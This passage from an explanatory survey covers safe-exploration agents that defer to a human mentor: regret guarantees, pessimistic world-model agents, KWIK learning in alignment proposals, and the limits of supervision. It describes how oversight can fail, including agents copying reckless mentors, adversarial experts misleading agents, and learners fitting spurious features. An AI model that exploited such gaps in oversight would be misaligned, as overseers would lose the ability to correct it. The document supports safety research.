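The assumptions are similar to those before, except that local generalization now covers the probabilities of moving to each next state. Under these assumptions, regret and the number of questions grow only as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states and irreversible actions.

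The algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also earns high rewards because the earlier guarantee holds for all suitable payoffs at once. The agent never sees payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever they are. The proof uses payoffs that represent the chance of moving into particular states. An agent with low regret for all of these must reach good states nearly as often as the mentor does.

### Familiarity in many dimensions

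The threshold ε determines when the agent treats a state as familiar. The table shows what the formulas give for 10,000 steps if each measurement runs from 0 to 1:

| | 2 dimensions | 9 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold ε | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Share of all states within ε of one stored state, at most | 0.7 percent | 0.08 percent |
| Share of steps with a random question | 22 percent | 63 percent |
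| Steps needed to bring random questions down to 1 percent | 10¹² | 10⁴⁰ |

In nine dimensions, two patients count as similar even if one measurement differs by 40 percent of its range, or if all nine differ by 13 percent. If L is 1, copying the mentor's treatment from one patient to the other could raise the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points. A threshold of 0.05 would be much safer, but the agent would need to store on the order of a trillion states to cover all the possibilities, compared with a few hundred in two dimensions. The formula gives a threshold that low only for runs of about 10 trillion steps or more.

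The agent still asks for help often, even with the looser threshold. Although the threshold is more than eight times as large, each stored state covers less of the space in nine dimensions than in two. The random questions alone take up most of the steps.

The guarantee is therefore useful only if a few measurements capture everything relevant to safety, though these can differ from the raw measurements. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres, a good description would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as very different. The agent needs an accurate way to measure how unfamiliar a state is, but it doesn't have to construct the description itself. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded data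 could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that needs no measure of similarity. It assigns a probability to each of a vast set of world-models, which can include every computable one. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

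To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much the mentor would earn in that world. It hands control to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. For example, if the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor's value is 0.8, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15 percent. It always defers if its worst-case value is zero.

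Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, the agent learns to choose the larger one more than half the time.

Their safety result covers any event that has never happened before and that a program of limited complexity can detect. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause such an event, even if its designers never described it or thought of it. This works because the set of models includes one that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, this model fits the data exactly as well as the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking the model into account and avoids the event.

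The required β can be very close to 100 percent. Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 1 percent, and the model that predicts zero reward forever after the event is a tenth as probable. To be 95 percent sure that the agent never causes the event first, the designer must set β to 99.995 percent. The protection also ends once the event has occurred. If the mentor gives a patient a drug that causes a reaction, and the world goes on as before, the zero-reward model is wrong and the agent discards it.

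Cohen and Hutter couldn't prove how soon the agent catches up with the mentor, and the calculations are impossible in practice for large sets of models. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the agent and give a rate for catching up. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent believes that a large negative reward is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects little gain from trying anything new and sees a risk of large loss. It calls on a mentor at random times and whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below. It nearly matches or outperforms the best of several mentors on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

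The mentors' workload falls slowly. At step t, the agent starts a random session with probability t^(−1/3), and the session lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ sets how much the agent values future rewards. For γ = 0.99, a session around step one million lasts 230 steps, and the agent acts alone for only about 100 steps between sessions, so a mentor is in control about 70 percent of the time. That share falls to about 26 percent around step one billion and 4 percent around step one trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen choose this schedule to prove their theorem, so a practical system might need less help. No computer could run their agent, or Cohen and Hutter's, exactly.

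### KWIK in proposals for AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as their operators intend, also took an interest in KWIK. In the article on reliable prediction discussed earlier, jessicat imagines a powerful system that predicts how people would answer yes-or-no questions. People would rely on its predictions where they are trustworthy and answer the other questions themselves. A KWIK learner could work this way by consulting, say, 100 experts, at least one of which is good, and asking a person whenever the experts that have done well so far disagree.

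*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the general problem inductive ambiguity identification. It illustrates the problem with a parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in the training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to recognize the weather. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would notice that the two hypotheses disagree about an American tank in sunshine, and would ask for help.

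Taylor and colleagues saw two advantages of KWIK over other methods. Many active learners assume that new cases resemble the training data, an assumption that fails if, for example, the Soviets start disguising their tanks. Conformal prediction gives sets of answers that contain the right one about 95 percent of the time, but in some settings even one error is too many. KWIK avoids both problems, at least in theory.

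They also named the obstacles. Efficient KWIK learners existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions with few inputs. The true hypothesis also had to be in the class. Szita and Szepesvári had relaxed that requirement, but their version could need exponentially many answers. In the conference talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Jessica Taylor, who worked on these problems at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained that the real universe won't be in the class because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head".

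Taylor's alternative was to give the system a probability distribution over possible answers and assume that it contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every hypothesis at least 1/k of the probability that an ideal distribution would. For k = 100, if the ideal distribution gives a hypothesis 50 percent, the system must give it at least 0.5 percent. At the time of the talk, MIRI had only initial results. Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on a similar assumption, that the true world-model starts with a positive probability. They make this plausible by including every computable model, which makes the calculations impossible to carry out.

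Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* raises a different doubt, about whether identifying an ambiguity is the same problem as learning a concept from as few answers as possible. A person who noticed the ambiguity in the tank pictures might describe the difference in words and ask which category the army had in mind. A KWIK learner can only ask for the label of one picture at a time, and it asks only if someone has included tank type among its hypotheses. If every hypothesis were about brightness, it would confidently label the American tank in sunshine as Soviet.

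### Whether the supervisor is available, competent and affordable

All these methods assume that someone can help whenever the agent asks. This is realistic for a truck that can wait at the depot for a reply, but less so for a surgical robot in the middle of an operation. Liaw and Plaut add that giving every AI system its own human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows.

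An agent can sometimes learn safely without help, even though abstaining gives it no information. It must know one kind of case where acting is beneficial, and the reward must change gradually as cases become less familiar. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in the known case and falls by at most 1 per unit of distance. At a distance of 0.7, the worst possible reward is −0.2, which is a small enough loss for the agent to risk. At a distance of 100, it could lose 99.5, so it abstains. If cases come at random from one fixed distribution, this agent's average regret approaches zero. But if every case is far from the known one, no agent can do well, because the evidence it needs is too dangerous to collect. The method also assumes that danger increases gradually, which isn't true of a bridge that either holds or collapses.

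An available supervisor may still be wrong. The guarantees in both papers by Plaut and colleagues compare the agent only with its mentor, so an agent that copies a reckless doctor can be reckless and still have no regret. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested agents that learn from bad experts. In the worst case, a mistaken expert gave no improvement, while an adversarial expert convinced the agent that it was in a different world and made it perform worse than it did with no expert data.

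For an agent that uses SAM, a supervisor's wrong answer can do the same permanent damage as a misread record. If the supervisor mistakenly approves an action that wouldn't work, SAM deletes a real precondition. Supervisors who take the action themselves can't mislead the agent in this way, because the result shows whether they were right, but they face the danger that the agent avoided.

Cohen and Hutter ask less of the mentor, who only has to avoid disasters when in control. A person can do this well without recognizing every dangerous plan a machine might propose. A doctor who sticks to standard treatments may never poison anyone, but might still approve an unfamiliar drug combination that turns out to be toxic. Asking mentors what they would do may therefore be safer than asking them to approve the agent's plan.

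A learner can also correct some errors in an expert's answers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that pays for expert answers and learns to adjust them. In one example, the expert's answer is always too high by 0.2 + 0.1x, where x is a known feature of the case that ranges from −1 to 1. Once the learner knows this pattern, it can subtract the error and get the exact value. But it can't discover the pattern from the expert's answers alone, so it needs some cases where the true value is revealed.

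The amount of supervision needed depends on how many agents share the answers. If a thousand identical trucks use one SAM model and update it immediately, the limit of 21 wrong refusals per action applies to the whole fleet, because each correction shortens the list for every truck. One supervisor could handle that easily if someone notices the refusals. But if the trucks differ in ways the fluents don't record, a correction that is right for one can be wrong for another. For example, a new truck might start well in the cold, and the shared model would then let an old one try it too.
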